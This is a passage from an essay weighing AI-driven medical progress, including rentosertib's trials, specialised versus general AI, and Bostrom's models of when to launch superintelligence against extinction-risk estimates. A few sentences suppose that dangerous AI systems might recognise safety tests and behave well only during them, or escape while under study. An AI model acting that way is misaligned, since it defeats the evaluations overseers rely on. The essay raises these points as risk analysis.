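Insilico Medicine (2026) announced in September that the first patient in a bigger trial had taken rentosertib. According to McTiernan (2026), in *Insilico's AI Drug Rentosertib Enters Phase III IPF Trial*, 320 patients at 47 centres in China will take the drug or a placebo for a year, and the main measure will be how fast their lung capacity declines. Xu and colleagues had asked for longer trials with patients from around the world. This one is longer but confined to China, though *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* lists an American trial planned for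 60 people. According to the registry, the main Chinese results are expected in October 2029.

AI is clearly not patients' only hope, since drugs found by more conventional methods are further along than rentosertib. The FDA approved one of them, nerandomilast, in October 2025. A year later, Bristol Myers Squibb announced that another, admilparant, had slowed the loss of lung capacity in a trial of about 1,255 people. *ALOFT-IPF* (Johnson, 2026) notes that the higher dose missed statistical significance and that the company had not yet published the size of the effect. Rentosertib works by a different mechanism, so it may still help patients whom these drugs fail.

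### What AI makes faster

Insilico Medicine's *AI Meets IPF* reports that the company now takes an average of 13 months to get from starting a project to choosing a molecule for development, compared with two and a half to four years in the rest of the industry. That saves 17 to 35 months. Bilodeau says developing a drug takes up to 15 years, so AI has removed roughly a tenth to a fifth of the wait. AIAIAI.FYI reproduces the FDA's figures for the trials that come after a molecule is chosen.

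| Stage | Usual time | Share of drugs that move on | What AI has changed so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a molecule | 2.5 to 4 years | No comparable figure | About 13 months at Insilico |
| Phase 1: is it safe, and at what dose? | Several months | 70% | AI drugs seem to pass more often |
| Phase 2: does it seem to work? | Several months to 2 years | 33% | No clear improvement |
| Phase 3: does it work in many patients? | 1 to 4 years | 25% to 30% | Too few drugs to tell |

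Together, the three percentages mean that only six or seven of every 100 drugs that enter trials get through all of them. If AI made every drug pass phase 1, the number would rise to between eight and ten. Doubling the success rate in phase 2 would help much more, but Primack and Rychlewski report the least progress there. They cite a paper in *Nature Reviews Drug Discovery* that found AI good at proposing drugs but much less good at predicting which will work in something as complex as the human body. Much of the trouble is that data about cells are patchy and so messy that one specialist doubts anyone can clean them up.

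Even with better predictions, much work remains. An investor Primack and Rychlewski consulted expects AI to help with statistics and paperwork, but not with opening hundreds of trial sites and finding patients for them. A successful drug also needs a factory and someone to pay for it. Drug Discovery News' *Machine learning drives progress in fibrosis treatment* includes a warning that the two older lung drugs will soon lose their patents and become cheaper, which will make them hard to displace. For many patients in poor countries, a cheap copy of an old drug may do more good than a better one they can't afford, as with the antiretrovirals.

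A superintelligence would face most of these delays too. If one designed a perfect treatment for pulmonary fibrosis tomorrow, doctors would still have to give it to people and wait for the results. More effective drugs need smaller trials, and a drug with twice the effect needs only about a quarter as many patients to prove that it works. But a trial would still have to last at least a year to detect a side effect that takes a year to appear. Treatments for ageing may be the slowest to test, since the surest way to show that they extend life is to measure how long people live.

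Perhaps better simulations will eventually replace some trials. KSL's *AI companies run virtual drug trials* (2026) reports that companies are already trying to do this. The need was evident in autumn 2026, when a muscular dystrophy drug that Novartis expected to bring in $5 billion a year failed a late-stage trial. But regulators would have to check the simulations against real patients before trusting them. Rule changes that made trials faster would also speed up drugs designed with specialised AI or without any AI.

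Supporters of AI argued in September 2026 that slowing the most advanced systems would delay life-saving medicines. This could be true of drugs nobody has designed yet, but not of rentosertib, which already exists and now has to get through a trial that follows each patient for a year.

### Are specialised tools enough?

Aguirre (2025), a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, argues in *Keep the Future Human* that we can have the medical benefits without the most dangerous kind of AI. Aguirre describes artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a combination of high autonomy, broad generality and high intelligence. A system may safely have one or two of these properties. AlphaFold is extremely good at its task but neither general nor autonomous, and a chatbot may be general but need constant supervision. Aguirre thinks the danger comes from combining all three at or above the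 level of the best humans, because such a system could replace people and eventually escape their control.

Aguirre therefore wants governments to cap the computing power that companies use to train and run AI. Companies would also be strictly liable for systems with all three properties, meaning that they would pay for harm even if they had been careful. Makers of more limited tools would get legal protection. He doesn't rule out more powerful systems forever, but thinks humanity should build them only once it knows how to do so safely.

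Every drug discussed here supports him to some extent, since none of them needed AGI. They give weaker support to his claim that tools can "revolutionize medicine". So far, specialised AI has produced some promising candidates and saved a year or two at the start of a long process. If that is all it ever does, the gap between tools and superintelligence could be enormous, and the crew's long route would save one person for every ten saved by the quick route.

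Amodei argues for more general AI in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He believes that a few broad discoveries, such as gene editing, drive much of the progress in biology, and that a small number of very able researchers make them. In his view, an AI that only analyses data would not remove this bottleneck. He imagines millions of copies of a system more capable than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, which would choose problems, invent methods and direct experiments. He thinks they could achieve 50 to 100 years of progress in five to ten, preventing most infectious disease, eliminating most cancers and perhaps doubling the human lifespan.

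Ageing is his best example. Rentosertib blocks one protein in one disease, but ageing damages nearly every tissue in different ways, and repairing one tissue may strain another. A system that modelled the whole body might find connections that a hundred separate tools would miss. It might also show why so many drugs fail in phase 2 trials, which would be worth far more than choosing molecules faster.

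This argument has force, and the success of AlphaFold doesn't refute it. Predicting a protein's shape was a well-defined problem with decades of good data, and most problems in medicine are very different. But this is also a problem for Amodei, because where data are missing, even a brilliant system has to run experiments. He accepts this, and lists slow experiments, scarce data and human institutions among the limits on what intelligence can do. His estimate already allows for these limits, but it is still a guess about a system that nobody has tested on such problems.

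Google DeepMind's official case provides even less evidence about necessity. Shah and colleagues expect "transformative benefits" from AGI and think that automating research could accelerate progress. They think it plausible that powerful systems will arrive by 2030. The AGI they have in mind matches the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks, so it need not be superintelligent. Faster research would not mean equally faster cures, because giving a patient a pill and measuring her breathing for a year is a physical task.

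There are also many possible systems between AlphaFold and one that nobody can control. Scientists can use a general model to read papers, suggest experiments and criticise trial designs while people control the laboratory and the budget. Progress would be slower than Amodei envisions, but this approach might keep much of the benefit. In his essay, he argues for going beyond narrow tools, but he does not show that we need an autonomous superintelligence. Anyone who wants to build one has to show how many more people it would save than the best supervised system. Johnnie Moore's claim that smarter-than-human machines are "completely unnecessary" for curing disease is also too confident. He is probably right about many individual diseases, but nobody knows whether he is right about ageing.

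### Safer does not mean safe

Biological tools also endanger third parties. Software that can design a molecule to block a disease may also help someone design a poison. Urbina and colleagues, in *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (2022), reported that a program their company used to avoid toxic molecules could be made to search for them. Similarly, tools that help researchers understand viruses may help someone engineer a pathogen, which could kill many people who had nothing to do with the tool.

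Turning a design into a weapon still takes materials and laboratory skill, which gives other people a chance to intervene. Shah and colleagues propose restricting dangerous capabilities to approved users and monitoring how people use them. These measures might slow some useful research, but much less than a ban would.

A general system with the same biological skill as a specialised tool would bring the same danger of misuse, and it might also do damage that no user had asked for. So specialised tools usually look safer. The exception would be a specialised tool that anybody could download and run without supervision, compared with a general system that its owner guarded closely. In trials, at least, the people most at risk are patients who have agreed to take part and hope to benefit, like the 71 in the first rentosertib trial.

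### Bed nets and a new drug

Some of the cheapest rescues don't require AI. Malaria still kills about 600,000 people a year, most of them small children in Africa. Insecticide-treated nets protect them while they sleep, and preventive drugs protect them through the rainy season. GiveWell has estimated that saving a life costs about $5,500 with nets and $4,500 with the drugs. These estimates draw on large trials in the places where people use the nets and drugs.

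Bilodeau writes that developing one drug could cost $2.6 billion. At $5,000 a life, the same money would save 520,000 people, or about 31 million years of life if each were a child with 60 years to live. If a new drug gave every patient with pulmonary fibrosis one extra year, it would take some 18 years to add as many years of life, even if it cost nothing to make and reached everyone. This assumes five million patients today and, on the survival figures above, about 1.4 million new ones annually. The drug does better in this comparison than one might expect because it would keep helping people who are not yet ill, long after a bed net had worn out.

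The comparison is also less simple for very large sums. Venture capitalists have put more than $40 billion into AI drug companies this decade. At $5,000 a life, that would save eight million people, or everyone who would die of malaria in 13 years, but the cost of saving each life would rise long before the money ran out. The investors also expect to get their money back with a profit, so we can't assume it would otherwise have paid for bed nets.

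Mosquito nets don't save people with cancer or scarred lungs, so they don't make AI unnecessary for those patients. Unlike the two routes in the lifeboat case, which led to the same ferry, these two rescues help different people, and the question is which of them to help. By Pummer's rule, a donor with $5,000 and no special tie to either group should probably buy nets. A chemist may do more good by working on drugs, because her training would be wasted on packing nets, and she can still give away part of her salary.

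Someone who ignores malaria can still cite rescue as a reason to build advanced AI. Suppose a doctor steps over a neighbour who has collapsed on his doorstep, then drives through a town at 90 miles an hour to reach a man having a heart attack. Neglecting the neighbour doesn't make the drive any less necessary for the man, and it would be unfair to let him die because his doctor is inconsistent.

But the people in the street have good reason to doubt the doctor's stated motive. He asks them to accept danger because lives matter so much, yet he would not spend five minutes saving one without endangering anybody. His real motive may be that he likes driving fast. If he also told them how sick the patient is and how little time is left, they would be wise to ask somebody else. An AI company that appeals to dying patients is in the same position when it does nothing for those it could easily save.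 Its argument may still be sound, but people who have nothing to gain from building the system need to check its estimates of the benefits and the danger.

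## Superintelligence against disease and ageing: Bostrom's surgery argument

A doctor who speeds to reach a dying man endangers people in the street who gain nothing from it. In a February 2026 working paper, the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that superintelligence is different because everyone it endangers will die without it. He thinks it could prevent most of the world's 170,000 daily deaths by curing every disease and making old people young again, so even a large risk that it kills us might be worth taking.

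Bostrom compares building superintelligence to bypass surgery for a patient with severe heart disease. He prefers this to the comparison with Russian roulette that opponents often make, because a person can avoid the danger of Russian roulette by refusing to play. Without the operation, the patient can expect to live a few more months, and his chance of dying on any given day is small but growing. The operation might kill him, but if it works he will have many healthy years. He has to weigh the two dangers and consider whether a better surgeon might be available next month.

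The comparison corrects the mistake of treating a world without superintelligence as if nobody died in it. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares called their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and Bostrom answers that one could equally say everyone dies if nobody builds it. But the heart patient would lose only months of life if the surgery failed, while the average person alive today would lose about 40 years if superintelligence killed them. The patient's family and country would also survive his death, whereas a failed launch of superintelligence might leave no survivors.

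In his paper, Bostrom sets this last difference aside by taking a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who already exist. He leaves future generations for later work. He also leaves out what he calls "arcane" matters, such as aliens and the moral status of digital minds.

### Forty years against 1,400

Bostrom first compares launching superintelligence today with never launching it. Without it, he estimates that the average person would live 40 more years, because life expectancy worldwide is about 73 and the median age is a little over 30. With it, he assumes that nobody's chance of dying rises with age. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country has roughly a 0.07% chance of dying in a year. Someone who kept that chance forever would live about 1,400 more years on average (1 ÷ 0.0007).

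If a launch has a probability x of killing everyone at once, the average person can expect (1 − x) × 1,400 years. Launching therefore raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any x below about 97%. At a 97% risk, the average person can expect 42 years, two more than she has now. If superintelligence left ageing alone and gave people only 60 years instead of 1,400, the limit would fall to 33%. Better lives raise it again. If each year after the launch were worth two of today's, the limits would be 98.6% and 66.7%.

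Doubts about the benefits matter less than one might expect. Suppose a well-behaved superintelligence had only one chance in ten of conquering ageing, and otherwise left people with their 40 years. Life expectancy after a successful launch would still average 176 years, and launching would raise life expectancy at any risk below 77%. The 1,400 years outweigh almost everything else in the calculation, so the argument depends a good deal on whether a year lived after age 1,200 counts for as much as next year.

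### When waiting stops paying

Developers could postpone a launch while researchers made the system safer, just as a patient can sometimes postpone an operation, but people would go on dying of disease and ageing in the meantime.

A simplified calculation, which is not Bostrom's own, shows how these two effects trade off. It ignores the value of life before the launch and considers only the chance that people alive today will reach a successful one. Suppose that one person in 40 dies each year, and that safety research cuts the risk of catastrophe by a tenth of its current level each year. Take 1,000 people and a starting risk of 50%. If the launch happens now, 500 of them get a long life on average. After a year's wait, 975 are still alive and the risk is 45%, so the average rises to 536. At a starting risk of 20%, the average is about 800 either way, because waiting a year leaves 975 people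 with an 82% chance. Below 20%, each year of waiting lowers the average.

In general, it pays to wait as long as

yearly fall in risk ÷ chance of success > yearly mortality.

At 20% the left side is 0.02 ÷ 0.8, or 1/40, which equals the yearly mortality. The rule comes from multiplying a person's chance of living until the launch by the chance that the launch succeeds, and finding the date when the product is greatest. If m is the yearly mortality and r is the rate at which the risk falls, waiting stops helping when the risk reaches m ÷ (m + r). In this example, the risk takes about nine years to fall that far from 50%. A fifth of the people alive today would have died by then, but the average person's chance of living to see a successful launch would be 64%, compared with 50% if the launch happened immediately.

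Bostrom also counts the years people live before the launch, and the low mortality that remains after it. His best waiting time is

t = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) ÷ (m₀ − m₁)],

where p₀ is the risk today and m₀ and m₁ are the yearly mortality before and after a successful launch. With the same figures, waiting stops paying at a risk of about 19%, so the simplified rule is close. The table gives some of Bostrom's results.

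| Yearly fall in risk | Risk today 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Never launch |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Wait 14.3 years | Wait 35.5 years |
| 10% | Launch now | Wait 8 months | Wait 9.4 years | Wait 13.8 years | Wait 15.9 years |
| 50% | Wait 7 months | Wait 2.6 years | Wait 3.9 years | Wait 4.6 years | Wait 4.9 years |
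| 90% | Wait 8 months | Wait 1.3 years | Wait 1.7 years | Wait 1.9 years | Wait 2 years |

The longest waits come when safety research moves at a moderate pace. If it goes very fast, it is soon finished, and if it goes very slowly, waiting achieves little and people might as well take the gamble while they are alive to benefit. If research achieves nothing, launching at once is best even at a 95% risk. That follows from the arithmetic, but it is a strange conclusion to draw from learning that nobody can make the machine safer.

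### Later years and the fear of losing everything

In all these results, a year of life in the distant future counts as much as next year. Many people care less about what happens to them later, and Bostrom allows for this by discounting future years at 3% a year. He says some borderline cases then move from launching at once to waiting a little.

If future years are discounted at 3% a year, a life expectancy of 1,400 years is worth about 33 years today and one of 40 years is worth about 18, so the highest risk worth taking falls from 97% to 44%. With a 50% risk, which is Irving's estimate, and safety progress of 1% a year, discounting changes the best choice from launching now to waiting 29 years. With no safety progress, the best choice is never to launch. If life after the launch would be twice as good as life now, launching at once is best again in both cases. At a 50% risk, the answer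 therefore depends heavily on how much somebody cares about her life centuries from now and how good she expects it to be.

Few people would toss a coin that doubled their remaining life on heads and killed them on tails. To reflect this, Bostrom's next model makes each extra year worth less than the one before, by an amount he takes from research in health economics. With a 50% risk, progress of 10% a year and life twice as good after the launch, the best time to wait before launch increases only from 6.7 years to 8.4.

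Someone with the preferences in this model would refuse the coin toss, but she would accept a 40% chance of dying today to double the life she had left. That seems far too bold for most people. If she would accept at most a 10% chance of death for the same gain, and her preferences otherwise followed the same kind of curve, she would accept at most a 42% risk to replace 40 years with 1,400, even if she did not discount the future.

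### A pause at the last moment

Bostrom expects safety research to go much faster once researchers can examine a finished superintelligence, test it under tight restrictions and use it to help with their work. He therefore divides the wait for its wide release into the time before it is built and a deliberate pause afterwards.

In Bostrom's scenarios, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first weeks or months of the pause and at 25% a year for about a year after that. The rate then slows to 5% or 10% a year, and finally to 2%. Under the simplified rule, this slowdown means the pause should be short. While the risk is falling by 25% a year, waiting is worthwhile until the risk is down to about 9%, but once the rate slows to 5% a year, waiting is worthwhile only if the risk is at least a third. Most of the best pauses in his model last months or a few years.

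If developers could also choose how quickly to reach the pause, Bostrom argues that it would often be best to hurry, because a month of safety research does more good once the system exists. He sums up the advice to hurry and then pause as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In one example, the system would normally take five years to arrive, but the best launch date is 1.3 years away.

A company that has raced to build superintelligence may be unable to pause before launching it. Bostrom says the current leader is only a few months ahead, and a pause by the leader lasts only until a rival catches up. If hurrying also made rivals hurry, there might be no pause at all, as in the race Tan describes. Bostrom's model also puts all the danger at the moment of launch. But a finished system could escape while researchers were studying it, or someone could steal it, so the pause would be dangerous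 too.

Another of his models adds tests. The risk might be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%, and at first each is equally likely, which makes the average 50%. The chance of failing a given test equals the risk, so a system with a 20% risk fails one time in five. If the system passed a test straight away, the developers could lower their estimate from 50% to about 20%. If it failed, they should raise it to about 80%. The best launch date therefore depends on the results, and the developers should launch soon if the tests go well and keep working if they don't. The average wait before launch is then usually no more than a year or two, unless the risk was high to begin with.

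This is sensible if dangerous systems tend to fail the tests. But if all dangerous systems recognised the tests and behaved well during them, a pass would be no reason to lower the estimate from 50%. Developers who trusted the tests would launch believing the risk was 20%.

Medical progress could also change the best time to launch. Bostrom imagines that we become confident of slowing age-related decline by 90% within five years, without superintelligence. Waiting 50 years for a safer launch might then lead to no more deaths than waiting less than ten years does now. On the simplified rule, if mortality fell from 1 in 40 to 1 in 400, the best wait when the risk starts at 50% would grow from nine years to about thirty. Specialised tools that treated ageing would therefore weaken the case for hurrying, as well as helping people directly.

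Bostrom doubts that weaker AI will cut death rates quickly, given how long trials take. He thinks nearly superintelligent systems are more likely to make the world more dangerous, for example by helping people make biological weapons. But he leaves out the same delay for a superintelligence's treatments. In his models, mortality drops as soon as the launch succeeds. If the treatments took ten years to arrive, more than a fifth of the people alive at the launch would die before they got them.

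### The old, the sick and the poor

The average person in these models has a 2.5% chance of dying each year, but Edith, the 85-year-old offered the factory's medicine, has about a 15% chance. Waiting helps her only while the risk of a failed launch is above 60%, so she should want a launch now. If the world waited nine years, her chance of reaching a successful launch would fall from 50% to 18%. The same wait would raise the chance for Tom, who is 25, from 50% to 79%, and another decade's wait would raise it further. Since there can be only one launch date, at least one of them must accept a date that is worse for them.

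Bostrom accepts that such conflicts exist. He argues that people who are old, sick, poor or miserable should generally want an earlier launch, because they have less to lose and may not live to see a later one. Many people think society should give extra weight to benefiting those who are worse off, a view philosophers call prioritarianism. He argues that, on this view, the right date for the world as a whole would also be earlier.

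One might object that Edith has already had a full life. Bostrom answers by imagining two patients, aged 10 and 20, who will both die at 30 unless treated, and a single dose of a drug that would keep one of them alive until 50. He thinks the 10-year-old has no stronger claim to it just for having lived less. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, more than two-thirds of whom would give up at most a month of their last year for excellent health, so old people who are ill clearly value staying alive.

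But his way of deciding who is worse off is questionable. He looks at how long people would live without superintelligence, and by that measure many old people in rich countries are worse off than the young. If the launch failed, though, Edith would have lived 85 years and Tom only 25. Anyone who gives priority to people with short lives should surely count the lives that the launch might cut short.

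The argument about the poor also assumes that they would get the treatments. Bostrom shows that poor people have fewer years left on average than rich people, even though poor countries have younger populations, but he sets aside broader questions about who would benefit. If Rosa's country got nothing, she would lose from any launch, so her poverty would be no reason to launch sooner.

A person may also care more about someone else's prospects than her own. Edith might want a later launch for her grandson's sake, but her grandson might want an earlier one for hers. Bostrom thinks these wishes roughly cancel out.

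### People who do not exist yet

Wishes for the future of humanity do not cancel out in that way, and when Bostrom posted the paper online, many readers objected that he had ignored those wishes. One thought that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have bet humanity's survival on a slim chance of immortality. Bostrom replied that he would not call the person-affecting view correct, or his view all things considered. He thinks it might deserve some weight alongside others, and that philosophers can usefully work out a view's implications without endorsing it.

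That is a fair defence of writing the paper but a weaker one of using its results, which change a great deal if we care even slightly about whether humanity survives. In the simplified example, the best time to launch is after nine years, when the risk of extinction is 20%. Waiting ten more years would lower the average person's chance of living to see a successful launch from 64% to 57%, and would cut the risk of extinction to about 7%. Many parents would accept that for their children's sake. The larger question of how much weight future generations should have arises more directly in the case for superintelligence as a protection against other threats.

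In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Haggstrom argues that the models also misrepresent people who are alive now. They measure a person's good almost entirely by how long and how pleasantly she lives, but most people want other things as well. He suspects that an ordinary person would think you were mad if you offered her a thousand years of life in return for even a 1% chance of an AI catastrophe in 2030. Some of the paper's readers argued similarly that existing people want their children to thrive and the world to go on.

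Bostrom replied that the wish for the world to go on belonged in a separate analysis of extinction, which he had set aside. This is unconvincing, because if existing people want humanity to survive them, that is one of their interests, and a view that counts the interests of existing people should count it. One reader defended him, arguing that people's spending and falling birth rates show far more concern for living relatives than for distant descendants. That may be true, but the wish doesn't have to be very strong to justify waiting another ten years.

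A reader raised a sharper objection to the 97% figure. Bostrom says in a footnote that the risk could also stand for the share of humanity we should expect to die. The reader pointed out that, by the same arithmetic, a machine certain to kill 97% of us and give everybody else 1,400 years of life would be better than no machine, yet hardly anyone would agree to switch it on. Bostrom answered that he had never called a 97% risk acceptable. He said the first model shows only that life expectancy would rise, and the later ones take into account more of what matters. He added that killing people by lottery might be worse than letting technology advance, even if the numbers were the same.

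Bostrom is right that the 97% figure is not a recommendation. But the later models still favour launching at risks of around 20%, and a machine certain to kill a fifth of humanity would kill more than 1.6 billion people. The difference between killing people and letting technology advance might help defend a government that declines to ban AI, but it doesn't help defend the company that builds the machine. The company is much more like the hospital making the gas.

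Even if only existing people matter, extinction could be worse than the models allow. Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, describes "equivalence views", on which extinction is bad only because of the suffering and early deaths it involves. Torres broadly accepts such a view but still thinks extinction in an AI catastrophe would be unimaginably terrible. People who knew it was coming might suffer in ways that other disasters don't cause, since they could no longer tell one another that it was not the end of the world.

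Bostrom's models assume that a failed launch leaves people no further years of life and causes no suffering. Including the suffering would hardly change the first model's result. If dying this way were as bad as losing another 40 years, the highest acceptable risk would fall only from 97% to 94%. Torres's argument works better against the view that extinction is nothing special because we will all die anyway.

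### What the patient may choose and what the surgeon must do

Bostrom does not argue that anyone must build superintelligence. He writes that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy, since nobody controls the launch date and attempts to change it could go wrong. A pause might come too early and discredit later ones, or drive the work to less careful countries. Enforcing it might require a worldwide police apparatus, and a temporary ban might become permanent. Haggstrom thinks Bostrom uses such disclaimers to distance himself from reckless conclusions that policymakers will take seriously anyway. That seems a little harsh, though Bostrom does advise readers to be "swift to harbor" and so bears some responsibility if some of them take it as a reason to speed up.

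Decker does draw the stronger conclusion. *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies* calls extinction a reshuffling of deaths that were going to happen anyway and concludes that "we must develop AGI". But a death at 25 instead of 80 takes away 55 years of life, which is why we try to save young people from drowning. Decker also points out that we endanger one another whenever we drive, and thinks that anyone who argues about how much risk is too much has already accepted consequentialism. But Foot, who was not a consequentialist, thought the numbers mattered when a tram driver had to choose between two tracks.

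Suppose a cardiologist tells a patient that a bypass would raise his life expectancy from one year to eight, with a 20% chance of killing him. Agreeing may well be prudent. He may also refuse, perhaps because he wants to be at his daughter's wedding next month. If he refuses and the surgeon operates anyway, she wrongs him, even if he wakes up cured. The prospect of a longer life is a reason for him to choose the operation, but it doesn't entitle her to perform it without his consent.

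Haggstrom complains that the paper does not mention consent. When a reader made a related point online, Bostrom replied that the patient presumably decides in the surgery example, and that analysing the odds can help whoever has to choose. That is true, but then the analysis is advice for patients and does not show that a surgeon must operate. Decker believes that everyone alive would accept some risk of death in exchange for immortality, while Haggstrom expects that most would be appalled by the offer. Neither gives evidence. The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence would have developers find out whether the public agrees before they build superintelligence.

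If the heart patient did agree, his surgeon would often have a duty to operate, because she already knows how, the hospital has paid for the equipment, no pill would work as well, and the operation endangers no other patient. Launching superintelligence would be like operating on all 8.2 billion people at once, so Edith could not have her operation unless Tom had his. Her need is a good reason for him to pay taxes towards her care, and perhaps to accept a very small risk, but it is hard to believe that it gives her a right to have him face a one-in-five chance of dying at 25. The launch would also fail the test used for mass vaccination, that a risk should improve each person's prospects, if waiting would serve Tom much better.

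It is also unclear who would have a duty to perform the operation. Bostrom treats the launch date like a knob that someone can turn, but says that in reality nobody fully controls it. A researcher, a company or a government can only make the launch somewhat earlier or later, and each affects what the others do.

The case for a duty would be strongest once a superintelligence had been built. Suppose a company had one, outsiders had good reason to think the risk was tiny, and people wanted it switched on. Withholding it to protect the price of an older product would then be much like hiding the forceps. That still would not show that anyone had been obliged to invent it.

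Until then, the models support safety research more strongly than building faster. In the simplified example, if the remaining risk fell by a fifth each year instead of a tenth, the best time to launch would be after seven and a half years, when the risk would be 11%. The average person's chance of living to see a successful launch would rise from 64% to 74%. A lower risk would help both Edith and Tom, whatever launch date the world chose. Researchers could work on lowering it without endangering either of them, provided their discoveries did not also help somebody build the machine sooner.

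## Superintelligence against pandemics, nuclear war and other threats to survival

Bostrom's surgery argument counts only people alive today, but superintelligence might also keep humanity from dying out. An engineered virus or a nuclear war could conceivably kill everyone. Bostrom thinks a well-behaved superintelligence could help states avoid war and counter new biological weapons. If it did, its builders would be rescuing humanity as a species as well as individual people.

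### A danger every year and a danger once

Suppose a family lives below a dam that has one chance in 1,000 of bursting each year. They could move to safe ground, but only by a mountain road on which one journey in ten now ends in a fatal crash. Workers are slowly making the road safer. The family would take the road only once, but the risk from the dam adds up every year they stay.

Pandemics and nuclear war are like the dam, and launching superintelligence is like the journey. Binder's simple 2021 model, which Bostrom summarises, weighs the danger from such threats against the danger of launching, with human survival as the only goal. In the model, a successful launch ends all the other dangers for good, and a failed one kills everyone. The waiting rule from the surgery argument applies again, with the yearly chance of extinction in place of the yearly death rate.

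Suppose that non-AI dangers have a 0.1% chance of ending humanity each year, and that the AI risk is 10% today and falls at a rate of 5% a year. The first year of waiting cuts the AI risk by about 0.5 percentage points and adds only 0.1 points of risk from other dangers. The yearly reduction in AI risk equals the added risk when the AI risk is about 2%, since 5% of 2% is 0.1%. Reaching that point takes roughly 33 years, and waiting that long raises humanity's chance of surviving both dangers from 90% to 95%.

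| Yearly extinction risk without AI | AI risk at which waiting stops paying | Best wait if the AI risk is 10% today |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.2% | 78 years |
| 0.05% | 1% | 46 years |
| 0.1% | 2% | 33 years |
| 0.3% | 5.7% | 11 years |
| 0.5% | 9.1% | 2 years |
| 1% | 16.7% | None |

Counting deaths from ageing gives a very different answer. If one person in 40 dies each year, waiting is no longer worthwhile at an AI risk of a third, so people who care only about their own chance of a long life should launch this AI immediately. More than half of them would die during a 33-year wait. But children would be born in the meantime, and humanity would survive the loss, as it has survived the death of every earlier generation. By the test of humanity's survival, only a danger that could kill everyone is a reason to hurry, and in this example that danger is 25 times smaller each year than an average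 person's chance of dying.

Waiting more than about 105 years to launch AI would be worse than launching it today, even if AI had become perfectly safe, because by then the other dangers would have had a 10% chance of ending humanity, the same as the risk of launching today. If the yearly risk from those dangers never fell below some fixed level, humanity would eventually die out, so even a very risky launch would be better than never launching. But this assumes that nobody ever finds another way to reduce those dangers.

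A government that cares mainly about its own country will accept a greater risk from AI. If it expects a 1% chance each year of being destroyed in a nuclear war, it should launch the AI once the AI risk is below about 17%, more than eight times the level that is best for humanity. A new safety technique that cut the risk from 20% to 15% might prompt it to launch at once. In the model, the earlier launch does little harm, because the government would have launched within four years anyway, at a risk of 17%. The earlier launch would matter only if, within those four years, other countries could have dissuaded the government or the threat of war could have passed.

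### How likely is extinction without AI?

The figure of 0.1% a year is close to what Ord's 2020 book *The Precipice* implies. Ord put the total chance of an existential catastrophe within a century at about one in six, with one in ten from AI. By existential catastrophe he meant extinction, a collapse from which humanity never recovers, or a permanent tyranny. He gave engineered pandemics one chance in 30, nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage one in 1,000 each, and natural pandemics one in 10,000. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* notes that he also gave one in 30 to unforeseen dangers and one in 50 to a mixed group that includes dystopias and nanotechnology.

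Excluding the risk from AI, these figures add up to about 9% a century, or a little under 0.1% a year. But more than a third of that comes from unforeseen dangers, and nobody can say how well a superintelligence would protect us from those. Preventing a nuclear war could save billions of lives, but on Ord's figures it would hardly change humanity's chance of surviving the century.

Ord's updated survey of the risks, *The Precipice revisited* (2024), said that the danger from climate change was falling and that the danger of nuclear war had grown since Russia invaded Ukraine. It also said that Covid had exposed weak institutions but led to better vaccines.

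Other forecasters give much lower figures. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for experts and for superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. Williams compares its results on pandemics with earlier estimates, the highest of which is Ord's 3.3%. The tournament's biological experts gave a 1% chance that pathogens would drive humanity extinct by 2100, and the superforecasters gave 0.012%. Only seven of the biological experts completed the final survey. The organisers had recruited some of the tournament's experts through groups that work on existential risk, so the biological experts were probably more worried than most biologists.

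*Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the Forecasting Research Institute's newest forecasts, from May and June 2026, of a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. If AI advances rapidly, the median expert puts the chance of such a catastrophe by 2100 at 15% and the chance of one caused by AI at 10%, which leaves very roughly 5% for all other causes. If AI advances slowly, the chance of an AI catastrophe falls to 2%. Experts think that is about 30% of the total risk, so other causes again account for about 5%.

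A 5% chance over the rest of the century is about 0.07% a year. But most disasters that killed a tenth of humanity would leave billions of survivors, so the yearly chance of extinction must be lower, perhaps far lower. At 0.01% a year, the best wait in the table is 78 years. Humanity therefore has less reason to hurry under the newest forecasts than under Ord's, though the newest forecasts also suggest that rapid AI progress is the greatest danger of the century.

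None of these numbers is very reliable. Ord said that each of his could easily be three times too high or too low, which would change the best wait from 33 years to about 11 or 56. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* calls even that range surprisingly narrow. titotal's *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* describes a survey in which AI experts' estimates of the chance of human extinction in the next five years ranged from one in 100 billion to one in ten.

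We also can't use forecasters' records on easier questions to decide whom to believe. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, experts and superforecasters did about equally well on 38 questions settled by mid-2025. But their estimates of the chance of extinction from pathogens differed by a factor of more than 80, so at least one group must be badly wrong.

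### Ten trillion lives a second

Whoever is right about the odds, we also need to know how much would be lost. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated how many people could live in our region of the universe if humanity settled it. The local supercluster of galaxies has about ten trillion stars, and if each could support ten billion people, we would lose more than ten trillion possible lives for every second of delay in settling it. A utilitarian who counts those lives seems to have an overwhelming reason to develop technology as fast as possible.

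Bostrom drew the opposite conclusion, that utilitarians should care far more about safety than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a short delay loses only a tiny fraction of the future, whereas extinction loses all of it. One percent of a billion years is ten million years, so he argued that cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

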